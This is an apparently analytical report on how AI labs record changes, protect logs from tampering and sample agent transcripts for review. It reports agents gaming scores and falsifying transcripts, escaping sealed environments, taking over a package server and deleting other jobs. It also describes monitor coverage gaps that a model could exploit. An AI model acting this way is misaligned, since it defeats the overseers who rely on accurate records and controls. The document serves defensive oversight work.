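Experiment trackers, which gather the settings and results of many runs in one searchable place, take over some of this work. MLflow, an open-source tracker, has an add-on that automatically records events from Inspect at set points in an evaluation. It can also match tasks across two evaluation logs and test whether the difference in results is statistically significant. *Extending Inspect framework integrating Weights and Biases* describes a similar add-on for a commercial tracker, meant for teams that had been searching local files or sharing logs on Google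 Drive. A shared run identifier links the entry for a run to the detailed trace of what the agent did. Because significance tests compare outcomes, a permission that widened without affecting the score will be noticed only if someone also compares the settings.

### Formats that leave out the important part

A lab can adopt a logging standard and still lack the evidence it needs, because of what the standard omits by default. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model or tool. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The call's arguments and result are "opt-in", as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, so software should leave them out unless the user asks for them. With these defaults, the log of the run on 10 March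 would have shown that the agent used the file-reading tool thousands of times, but not which files it opened.

The defaults are reasonable because prompts and outputs can be very large and may contain personal or confidential information that the staff who maintain a server should not read. The conventions also cover commercial products, and a company may have a legal duty to keep customers' conversations out of its operational logs. For systems in production, the conventions suggest storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This would suit a research lab too, as long as the people who review agents' behaviour can access the separate store.

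OpenTelemetry labelled the fields for generative AI as still in development and has since moved the conventions to their own repository. A lab that relies on the conventions should record which version it used, because a field renamed between versions may otherwise look like a change in the agent.

Inspect, by contrast, stores the messages in full, because an evaluation log is meant to let someone examine what the model did. Until a release of 25 October 2026, however, a fault in its recording meant that the model inputs and outputs in a log could change if an agent later edited a message in place.

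### What still needs a person

People have to record why the engineer widened the permission, what she expected to happen and whether anyone agreed to it, because no tool can work these out. But people forget, or decide a one-line edit is too small to mention. Automatic capture is more reliable for the facts of a run, but it records only what the software can observe, and a long list of differences between two runs doesn't show which were deliberate.

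It makes sense to have software draft the register entry. When someone saves a new version of a prompt or settings file, the system can fill in what changed, the old and new text, the author and the time, leaving the author to enter the reason, the expected effect and how to undo the change. Staff will sometimes just type "fix", but even a poor entry is better than none because it gives a date and a name to start from. The system could also block official runs from starting while the folder contains unsaved edits. Researchers would find that irritating during exploratory work, so the rule is best kept for runs whose results will support a decision.

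### A prompt edit that avoided review

Even a sound procedure fails if people can change the live system without going through it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa when answering users on the social network X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised system prompt change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's post, which appears in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes.

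xAI must have had some kind of record, because it gave the time of the edit so precisely. It did not publicly name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review. xAI had also attributed an earlier incident, in February 2025, to an unauthorised prompt change, which it blamed on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. In both cases the explanation comes entirely from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the edit as the act of one person.

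xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could review each change. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and, as CNBC Africa reported, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Of these, only the extra checks would prevent a repeat, and xAI did not describe them. Publication creates something like a public change register, but an employee who can edit the live prompt directly can leave the published copy as it was. The monitoring team might then notice strange answers, after users had received them.

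A stricter remedy is to have the live system load its prompt only from the reviewed store, so that edits made elsewhere have no effect. Failing that, software can regularly compare the prompt in use with the last approved version and alert someone if they differ. This applies the comparison from the worked example to a product that is always running.

### Training on reasoning by accident

Somebody decided to make the Grok change and kept it out of review, but a change can also happen by accident. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them, and it discovered that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because a model whose written reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide its actual reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the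 software behind its production environments.

A change register could not have recorded this accident, because no one would have thought there was anything to enter. The run record could have exposed it if it had a field listing which parts of the model's output the training process used. If the accident taught a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, the reasoning in its later transcripts is also worse evidence of what it is doing. Anthropic does not name the affected models or give the fraction of runs affected, so outsiders cannot tell which transcripts to discount.

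In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that rewards and environments must now meet, and added technical safeguards against accidental training on reasoning. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it during the freeze. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. It required each repaired environment to pass a rebuilt review before it could be used in another training run.

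Stopping changes let staff take an inventory that was still accurate when they finished it. Recertification then gave each repaired environment a dated approval of a known version, which a register needs as its starting point when the earlier history is unreliable. The major drawback was that the production environments went about a month without changes. A lab whose register had always been dependable might have needed only to check the entries since the last review.

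The 10% figure combines trivial faults with serious ones, so it does not show how much the flawed environments changed any model. Anthropic has some evidence that the serious faults matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its container and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. A few such environments in a large production mix would probably have a weaker effect, since every environment in this experiment allowed cheating. Anthropic also acknowledges that some flawed environments still get past its checks.

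### Systems that rewrite their own code

Some research systems change themselves as part of their normal operation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with an archive containing one programming agent. At each step, the system picks an agent from the archive as a parent. A language model proposes an improvement based on records of the parent's failures, and the parent edits its own code to make a new version. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The weights of the underlying language model do not change. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

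The archive keeps each version together with its parent, so a researcher who finds odd behaviour in a late version can step back through its ancestors until the behaviour disappears, then read the edit that introduced it. This proved useful when the researchers tried to have the system reduce false claims about using tools. One version scored well by removing the markers that the scoring method relied on to detect those claims, so anyone looking only at the score would have thought it had succeeded.

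Such a system records many of the register's fields automatically. The parent is the author of the change, the proposal gives the reason and expected effect, and the benchmark results are the tests. Reversing a change means returning to an ancestor. Approval has to be recorded separately, because the archive admits any child that still works, whether or not a person has looked at it. A lab that wants to use one of these agents therefore needs to mark the last version that a person approved and compare the current version with it. The lineage covers only changes to code, so if an agent also learns from a notes file or shared storage, the lab needs to save a copy of those for each version as well.

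### Approving a range of changes in advance

A committee cannot approve every version of a system that changes daily, and Kwon and Casper's example of an internal model shows what can happen when it approves only the first. Medical regulators face a similar problem with devices that use machine learning. The maker of such a device ordinarily needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device.

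In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks that a plan describe the specific modifications the maker intends, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided that accuracy on a fixed set of test cases stays above a stated level. If a new version passes, the company can release it without another submission but still has to document the change. The plan does not cover a version that fails the test or one that is meant to detect tumours as well.

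An AI lab could write a similar plan for an internal agent. Its approvers might allow daily retraining on the company's code as long as the agent's tools, permissions and network access stay the same and its score on a test of hacking skill stays within five points of the approved version's. The register would then hold a short, mostly automatic entry for each day's version, while a change that widened file permissions, like the one in the worked example, would go back to the committee. Agreeing in advance which changes need a new decision answers much of the complaint that record-keeping slows research.

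The comparison with medicine is weakest on testing. The maker of a stroke detector can measure how well it does its one job. A general-purpose agent may change in ways that no test in the plan covers, as OpenAI found when a reward for one personality spread a verbal habit to the others. An outside regulator also approves medical plans. A lab that approves its own plan can widen it whenever it becomes inconvenient, so the register also needs to record changes to the plan, with the same fields for the reason and the person who agreed.

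## Making records complete and hard to alter

Comparing run records can reveal an unrecorded change only if the lab can trust the records. A record is complete if nothing is missing, has integrity if nothing has changed since the software stored it, and is truthful if each entry was correct when written. In the example of the widened file permission, the register was incomplete because the engineer made no entry. If she had made one and altered its date a month later, the register would have lost its integrity. If she had written that the tool could still open only the task folder, the register would have been untruthful.

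Completeness and resistance to alteration need separate safeguards. Cryptography can show that a stored entry has changed, but not whether the entry was accurate when it was made or whether some events were never recorded.

### Finding gaps in a log

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to give each one a sequence number. The logger, the program that writes the log, numbers each run's entries from 1, so a jump from 57 to 59 shows that an entry is missing. Numbering alone does not reveal entries lost from the end of a run, because a log that stops at 57 looks like the complete log of a shorter run. The logger should therefore finish each run with a closing entry that gives the total number of entries, and staff should treat a log without one as incomplete.

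A ten-minute gap in a log may mean that the agent did nothing or that the logger crashed. To tell the two apart, engineers have the logger send a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at regular intervals whether or not there is anything to record. A second machine monitors the signal and alerts someone if it stops. If the monitor ran on the logger's machine, one crash could disable both the logger and the alarm.

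Both methods assume that events reach the logger in the first place. At Anthropic, some did not for about eleven months.

### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic runs classifiers, models that read exchanges with Claude and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Their employers had vetted them, but Anthropic had not.

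The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the recording of the classifiers' flags, so nothing from these platforms reached the people who review flagged traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, gives the same dates and figures. Both accounts rely on what Anthropic chose to disclose, so neither independently confirms those details.

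Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, it could search them later. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human users had written during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with a possible harmful use but no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, though it depends on one AI model having flagged the right transcripts.

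The gap also undermined a published risk rating. Anthropic's first Risk Report, issued in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, rated the risk as very low. Anthropic has since changed that rating to low and admitted that the report had not considered the contractor platforms.

Comparing the review system's flags with a count from another system could have exposed this gap. The servers had handled millions of exchanges from these platforms, while the review system had received no flags from them. Working classifiers should have had plenty to report, since more than 1,100 of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 later flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. A lab can also test each route directly by sending a message that should raise a flag and checking that the flag arrives. A heartbeat would not have exposed the gap, because the logger was presumably working normally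 for other traffic, and sequence numbers would not have helped, because a flag that the software never records leaves no hole in the numbering.

### Reconciling transcripts with other records

Comparing a log with records that another system keeps for its own purposes is called reconciliation. Accountants do it when they check a company's books against its bank statements. A lab can use at least three kinds of record for this:

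- Network equipment records the connections that leave a container. If no transcript contains a tool call to explain a connection, either the transcript is incomplete or something other than the agent made the connection.
- The identity system records logins and the issue of access keys. If someone uses a run's login after the run has ended, the login has leaked or the agent has found a way to keep working.
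- Billing or usage records count the requests and tokens that each model has processed. If they show more tokens than the stored transcripts contain, transcripts are missing.

Even if every run has its own login, most mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as a request that timed out and succeeded on the second attempt, or two clocks that differ by a few seconds. Staff need to work out how often these mismatches normally occur before they can notice an unusual rate.

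OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from identity records, not from someone reading a transcript. Hugging Face later reported that, in its own investigation, it had found the package server's hostname and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face's records are stronger evidence than anything OpenAI kept about itself because they came from a company that the agents had attacked.

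In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. They had used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Regularly reconciling each key's usage with its holder's assigned work might have revealed the misuse sooner, without the tip.

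Network records matter most for Anthropic's hacking tests, where an environment described as sealed had a live connection. In a follow-up letter to the company, Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked about the network logs of those environments and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. In August he had already asked about unusual activity, and he writes that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The answer would show whether the connection was invisible at the time or equipment had recorded it and nobody had looked.

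Reconciliation can show that a transcript is missing, but it can't recreate what was in it. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. People noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record.

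### What coverage figures leave out

Labs sometimes publish the share of their traffic that monitors read. The August Risk Report gives separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic at Anthropic as of mid-July 2026 (ai.rud.is and thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Reply only | All |
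| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding harnesses | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also reads everything that the reply-only monitor flags. The top row covers most but not all internal users, and only certain harnesses and replies with extended reasoning. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic.

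According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic samples whole runs at that rate, it had about a 1% chance of picking at least one of the six runs it found in July. If it samples single requests, a long run has many more chances to be picked.

OpenAI has said it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That figure does not cover training and evaluation runs, where the message board grew, so a lab could report it accurately and still miss the whole incident. Even within coding traffic, ten thousand of every ten million requests would go unmonitored.

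The percentage of requests that a lab reports monitoring also depends on how it counts the total. If it counts only the requests that reached its logger, traffic that bypasses the logger is missing from both the monitored requests and the total, so the percentage stays high. This calculation could have left out Anthropic's contractor platforms, while a count from the servers that run the models would have included them.

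These gaps bear on Anthropic's case that its systems are safe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs part of that case as a chain of claims: a model that behaves harmfully will probably do so more than once, many of the attempts will occur in traffic that monitors read, the monitors will catch at least one, and staff will then act. Suppose monitors read a quarter of the traffic and recognise every harmful attempt they read. If ten attempts are spread at random across the traffic, the chance that all ten go undetected is under 6%, but it rises to 98% if all ten occur in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

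The chain therefore holds only if harmful behaviour doesn't cluster where coverage is thin, and the hacking incidents did cluster there. Anthropic also concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Its recent models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that intended to use a weakness would have a reason not to name it. thezvi suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, so that no traffic reliably escapes it. The bottom row of the table describes something close to this, but at a very low rate and with interruptions.

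Anthropic says it aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it gathers and keeps logs of all critical AI development and has AI analyse them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) had already acknowledged errors in its monitoring processes and described the standard of rigour as insufficient for more capable models.

### Showing that a stored entry has changed

The lab needs to know that nobody has altered an entry after it was logged. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

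In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash before it. If m_i is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then

h_i = H(h_(i-1), m_i)

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries based on the earlier example, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column gives the hashes that result if someone changes the second entry to "file-reading tool unchanged".

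| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: 205 of 500 solved | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2 | 6 March: file-reading tool can open any file | a93e | 07d2 |
| 3 | 10 March: 290 of 500 solved | 6b80 | e415 |

If the editor changes only the text, a checking program recomputes the second hash and gets 07d2, which does not match the a93e in the log. If the editor also replaces that hash with 07d2, the program uses it to compute the third hash and gets e415, which does not match the 6b80 in the log. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every hash from the second entry to the end.

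That is easy for someone who can write to the whole log. Every hash in the resulting chain is correct, and the chain differs from the original only in ending with e415 instead of 6b80. Only someone who kept a copy of 6b80 elsewhere will notice.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, the hashes of the two remaining entries, 4f1c and a93e, are still correct because neither depends on later entries. Again, only someone who holds the hash 6b80 can tell that an entry is missing.

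The lab therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone or something outside the control of the log's administrators and the lab's AI agents, such as an outside auditor or a separately run system. If the lab sends it every hour, an editor can change at most the last hour of entries without risking detection. A full-length hash is typically 32 bytes long and does not reveal the text, so the lab can give it to outsiders and still keep the log confidential.

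*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect existing log entries from an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. The logging machine starts with a secret key that a trusted machine also holds. It authenticates each entry with the current key, uses a hash function to derive the next key from that one, and then erases the old key. Because nobody can reverse the hash function, an attacker who takes over at entry 1,000 cannot forge the first 999 entries.

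Agents gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server on 26 June. If the server had changed its logging key at every entry, investigators could have trusted what it logged before that date, even if the agents had tried to rewrite it. They would still have needed other evidence for the days until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, because an intruder with the current key can write false entries that look genuine.

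A lab with limited time should start with reconciliation, because most of the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved gaps, unread logs and false descriptions, and hash chains would have made little difference to them. Hash chains are still worth adding because they take little work, and agents have already taken control of one server and tried to change their own message logs.

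### Proving that one transcript belongs to the log

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an outsider has to work through every later entry up to the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. With four transcripts A, B, C and D, the root combines a hash of A and B with a hash of C and D. To prove that C belongs to the log, the lab supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The outsider computes the root from these and compares it with the root the lab committed to earlier.

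Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof for a transcript. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, which is fewer than 2^18 (262,144), so a proof for any one of them needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for one of the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search would need 29 hashes.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this idea for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assume that the server keeping the log may be dishonest, so they require it to prove that an event is still present and that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added. They estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but takes about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

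Certificate Transparency, published as a technical standard in 2013, uses such trees on a large scale. Browsers rely on certificates to verify a website's identity, so a false certificate can let an impostor read private traffic. The companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs, and each log regularly signs its current root. Anyone can ask for proof that a certificate is in the log and that earlier entries have not been changed or removed. A dishonest log operator could still show different roots to different people, so those who monitor the logs need to compare the roots they receive.

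An AI lab could adopt much of this by giving the same root to two or more outside bodies at the end of each day. If the lab later handed over a transcript, they could check that the text had not changed since then, but not whether the lab had left out a run before computing the root. A website owner can search the public logs for certificates issued in its name, but no outsider knows how many runs a lab carried out on a given day. The lab would also have to commit to a count of its runs, and someone would have to check it against billing or server records.

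### Keeping the logger out of the agent's reach

None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. At a minimum, the system under observation must not be able to write to the log or control the program that does. If an agent can change the logger, it can produce a false entry, and the hash chain will then make that entry hard to correct. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the control environment, and to use several independent controls.

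The logger should run outside the agent's container, under a login the agent does not have, and immediately send each entry to storage where nobody can overwrite it. This protects the records of the agent's written output and requests. Records of what happened inside the container are less reliable, because they come partly from programs the agent may have altered. For important facts, such as whether a run reached the internet, the lab needs a second record from equipment the agent cannot tamper with.

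A truthful record also has to identify things by their content. Beginning on 9 July, an agent at OpenAI tried to make the package server store software it had chosen under the name of a trusted test image, and succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the substitute. If one had, a run record containing only the image's name would have been wrong, even if the logger had worked perfectly. A hash of the image's contents would have revealed the difference.

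### Two accounts of falsified transcripts

In METR and Redwood Research's investigation, Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. At first, this seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors use.

Both statements may be accurate. OpenAI's covers only the attempts it observed, and it concerns the logs that particular programs read. A log can also reach those programs unaltered and still contain a false account of an action. Neither report settles whether this explains the difference, so for now it would be unwise to cite OpenAI's sentence as evidence that the transcripts are accurate throughout.

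The 7% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI agents in general either, because the investigators' transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board. Many of those agents had impossible tasks and were sharing ways to cheat, so the rate could be far lower among ordinary runs.

The agents apparently tampered with the record to protect their score. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained the answer in an unintended way. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A lab can create a real incentive to tamper by using its monitors in training, because the record then does affect the score.

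### Why monitors' verdicts should stay out of the reward

If a lab lowers the reward whenever a monitor flags a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing the plan down. Both earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either. Afterwards the monitor raises fewer flags, and staff cannot tell whether the behaviour has improved or the record has become less accurate.

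The lab stands to lose evidence like the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, which was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scoring program and made those attempts easier to find.

The August Risk Report gives figures for Anthropic's accidental training on reasoning, which the company's post at the end of August described without naming models. According to the figures thezvi quotes, a model's reasoning was exposed to the reward in an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He treats these as lower bounds because Anthropic has more than once believed it had removed almost every source of the problem and then found others. By his account, Anthropic thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it sees no sign that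 the reasoning became less faithful.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading written reasoning in the logs might lead staff to conclude wrongly that bad behaviour was unintentional. If a lab uses that reasoning to start training a later model, the later model's reasoning could also be misleading.

A lab has to respond when it discovers cheating, and a strict rule against using monitors in training limits its options. It can still repair the environment that rewarded the cheating or go back to an earlier checkpoint, since neither requires rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor. Monitors can also influence training without supplying a reward. Anthropic, for example, uses its training monitors to filter fine-tuning examples. This removes the bad examples the monitor catches but keeps those it misses, so a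 model could still learn from the behaviour the monitor is worst at spotting. The pressure towards such behaviour is probably weaker than with a reward, because the model is not repeatedly trying out answers against the monitor.

thezvi goes further and argues that using the results for anything beyond a last-resort alarm will teach models to hide their reasoning. That seems too strict, because it would rule out repairing a broken environment that a monitor had found. A more workable arrangement is to keep at least one monitor entirely out of training, including the filtering of examples, and compare its flags with those of the monitors that training has used. If the training monitors go quiet while the separate one keeps finding the same behaviour, the lab has reason to think that the model has learned to get past them.

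## Choosing which logs to read and spotting a change in them

A lab can keep complete, tamper-evident logs and still miss a change because nobody reads the part that shows it. Labs log far more text than their staff can read, so someone has to decide which transcripts to read and which measurements should prompt them to read more.

### The cost of reading everything

In UK AISI's case study of agents attempting hacking tasks, many of the 6,390 transcripts were more than 10,000 words long. If each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review were 10,000 words long, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 94,000 hours, or 47 working years, to read them all.

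AI models read faster, but using them costs money. UK AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, such as a refusal. At that rate, asking one question about all of Anthropic's runs would cost about £47,000. The scan also left out the models' hidden reasoning and the tools' replies, and including them would have cost more. A large lab could afford this, but it would have to pay again for each new question.

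### What scores miss

Transcripts can reveal problems that scores don't show, though reading only the scores would take much less work. In UK AISI's study, the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. But 31% of the transcripts from one of these models contained a warning that it had run into its developer's usage policy. The score did not show this, and UK AISI could not tell how many more tasks the model might otherwise have solved.

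The researchers found such problems by reading a few failed attempts, noting anything odd and then writing searches to count it. Sometimes a simple count was enough to point to a problem. For example, they noticed that about 30% of another model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and then measured how often that model had refused its tasks.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported similar surprises in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They made 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000, and used AI models to help read the logs of four benchmarks. Some agents had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Data leakage in one harness made its results worthless, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. One benchmark told agents not to guess, so some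 models withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

An automated analysis of 2,184 of these transcripts, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025), also suggested why agents succeed or fail. It reports that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution, while five extra steps raised the chance of success by only 3%. Many failures came from faulty tool calls and wrongly formatted answers, which a pass rate doesn't distinguish from a lack of skill.

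Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on these findings in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Someone who approves an agent because of its score assumes that the score reflects its ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent reached its results by acceptable means. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the score.

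Their main example is TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' requests under an airline's written policy. They used AI readers, then checked each task themselves, and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose, on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

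The figures imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Part of that gap arises because the researchers started with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time. Their AI readers also examined only failed runs, so they would have missed a task that a grading error had made too easy. The flaws still seem real, since a team at Amazon had separately identified 20 of the 25 tasks.

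Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle with the objection that people should simply build better benchmarks, but they think no designer can foresee every shortcut. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this view, because both labs had designed their tests assuming that agents could not reach the internet.

### Random samples

The simplest way to choose transcripts is at random. If staff read a fraction f of all runs and k runs are affected, the chance of picking at least one affected run is about

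1 − (1 − f)^k

For the six affected runs in Anthropic's July review, this formula gives a 6% chance that a 1% sample would include at least one. For a 95% chance, staff would have had to read about 39% of the 141,006 runs, or roughly 55,000.

A sample with no problems in it can still leave many affected runs unread. Suppose staff read 1,410 runs, or 1% of the total, and find nothing. If a fraction p of all runs is affected, the chance of this result is about e^(−1,410p), which falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,410, or 0.21%. Staff can therefore be 95% confident only that p is below 0.21%. Statisticians call this shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size the rule of three. Across all 141,006 runs, that limit allows for about 300 affected ones, which is 50 times the number Anthropic found.

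Random reading is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Reading 60 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs in 5% of runs. Reviewers also don't need to predict where problems will be. It makes sense for a lab to read a small random sample regularly, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that a rare and serious event has not happened.

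### Sampling by environment

Four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from one scenario, a capture-the-flag exercise. Staff who read a few runs from every scenario might have found the problem sooner, but this depends on how many runs the capture-the-flag exercise had and how many of them showed the problem.

Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 282 scenarios, an invented number that gives an average of about 500 runs per scenario. Reading five runs from each scenario takes the same effort as reading a 1% random sample of all the runs. The table shows each method's chance of picking at least one run in which the fault is visible.

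| Runs in the faulty scenario | Runs that show the fault | 1% random sample | Five runs from every scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 4 | 4% | 72% |
| 20 | 20 | 18% | 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 99% | 100% |

Sampling by scenario has no advantage in the first row, because four runs are as hard to find among 500 as in the whole collection. It does much better with small scenarios, which a random sample can easily miss entirely. This matters for a lab that keeps adding new environments, since a new one has few runs and nobody has checked it yet.

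The last two rows describe a fault that every run reveals, such as a tool that always returns an error. An open internet connection is also present in every run of an environment, but the transcript shows the connection only if the agent uses it. Logging a connection test at the start of each run would move this fault from the second row to the third.

A single discovery also tells staff where to read next, starting with every other run of the same exercise.

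### Reading after a change, and reading the odd cases

Staff can also use a change register to choose which logs to read. Whenever someone changes a tool, a permission or the network access, staff can read 50 runs from just before the change and 50 from just after. If the change has caused a new behaviour in 5% of runs, the later group has a 92% chance of containing an example. If the behaviour appears in only 1% of runs, the chance falls to about 40%.

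Reading logs when a change is entered in the register is probably the best use of limited reading time, since staff know what to look for and have something to compare it with. But this works only for changes that someone enters. Nobody at OpenAI decided to give agents a message board, so no entry would have prompted anyone to read the logs. The register can also miss changes made at another company. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and without changing the address for requests.

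Staff can also look for runs that seem odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that nearly reached a length limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. At OpenAI, long attempts at tasks no model had ever solved would have been a good place to start, because nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were of that kind. This is easier to see in hindsight, but failed attempts at apparently impossible tasks are an obvious place to look for cheating.

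A deliberately uneven sample gives misleading totals unless staff correct for it. If they read one in 10 failed runs and one in 100 successful ones, each problem they find in a failed run represents about 10 such runs, and each problem they find in a successful run represents about 100.

### False alarms from a monitor that reads everything

A monitor can read every run, so it avoids the problem of sampling, but someone has to check its flags. Suppose a monitor reads all 141,006 runs, catches all six affected ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 1,410 false flags and six true ones, so only one flag in 236 is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person about six weeks.

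That is still far better than reading 55,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one affected run. However, most of the work is reading harmless runs, so the lab would need to lower the rate of false flags to reduce it. Making the monitor better at catching real incidents would not help with this.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that searches for rare, dangerous actions focus on avoiding misses, because rare cases are easy to check by hand. This holds for distinctive actions, such as deleting a database, which a search can find with few mistakes. But when behaviour takes judgement to recognise, rarity makes checking harder, because a larger share of the flagged cases will be false alarms.

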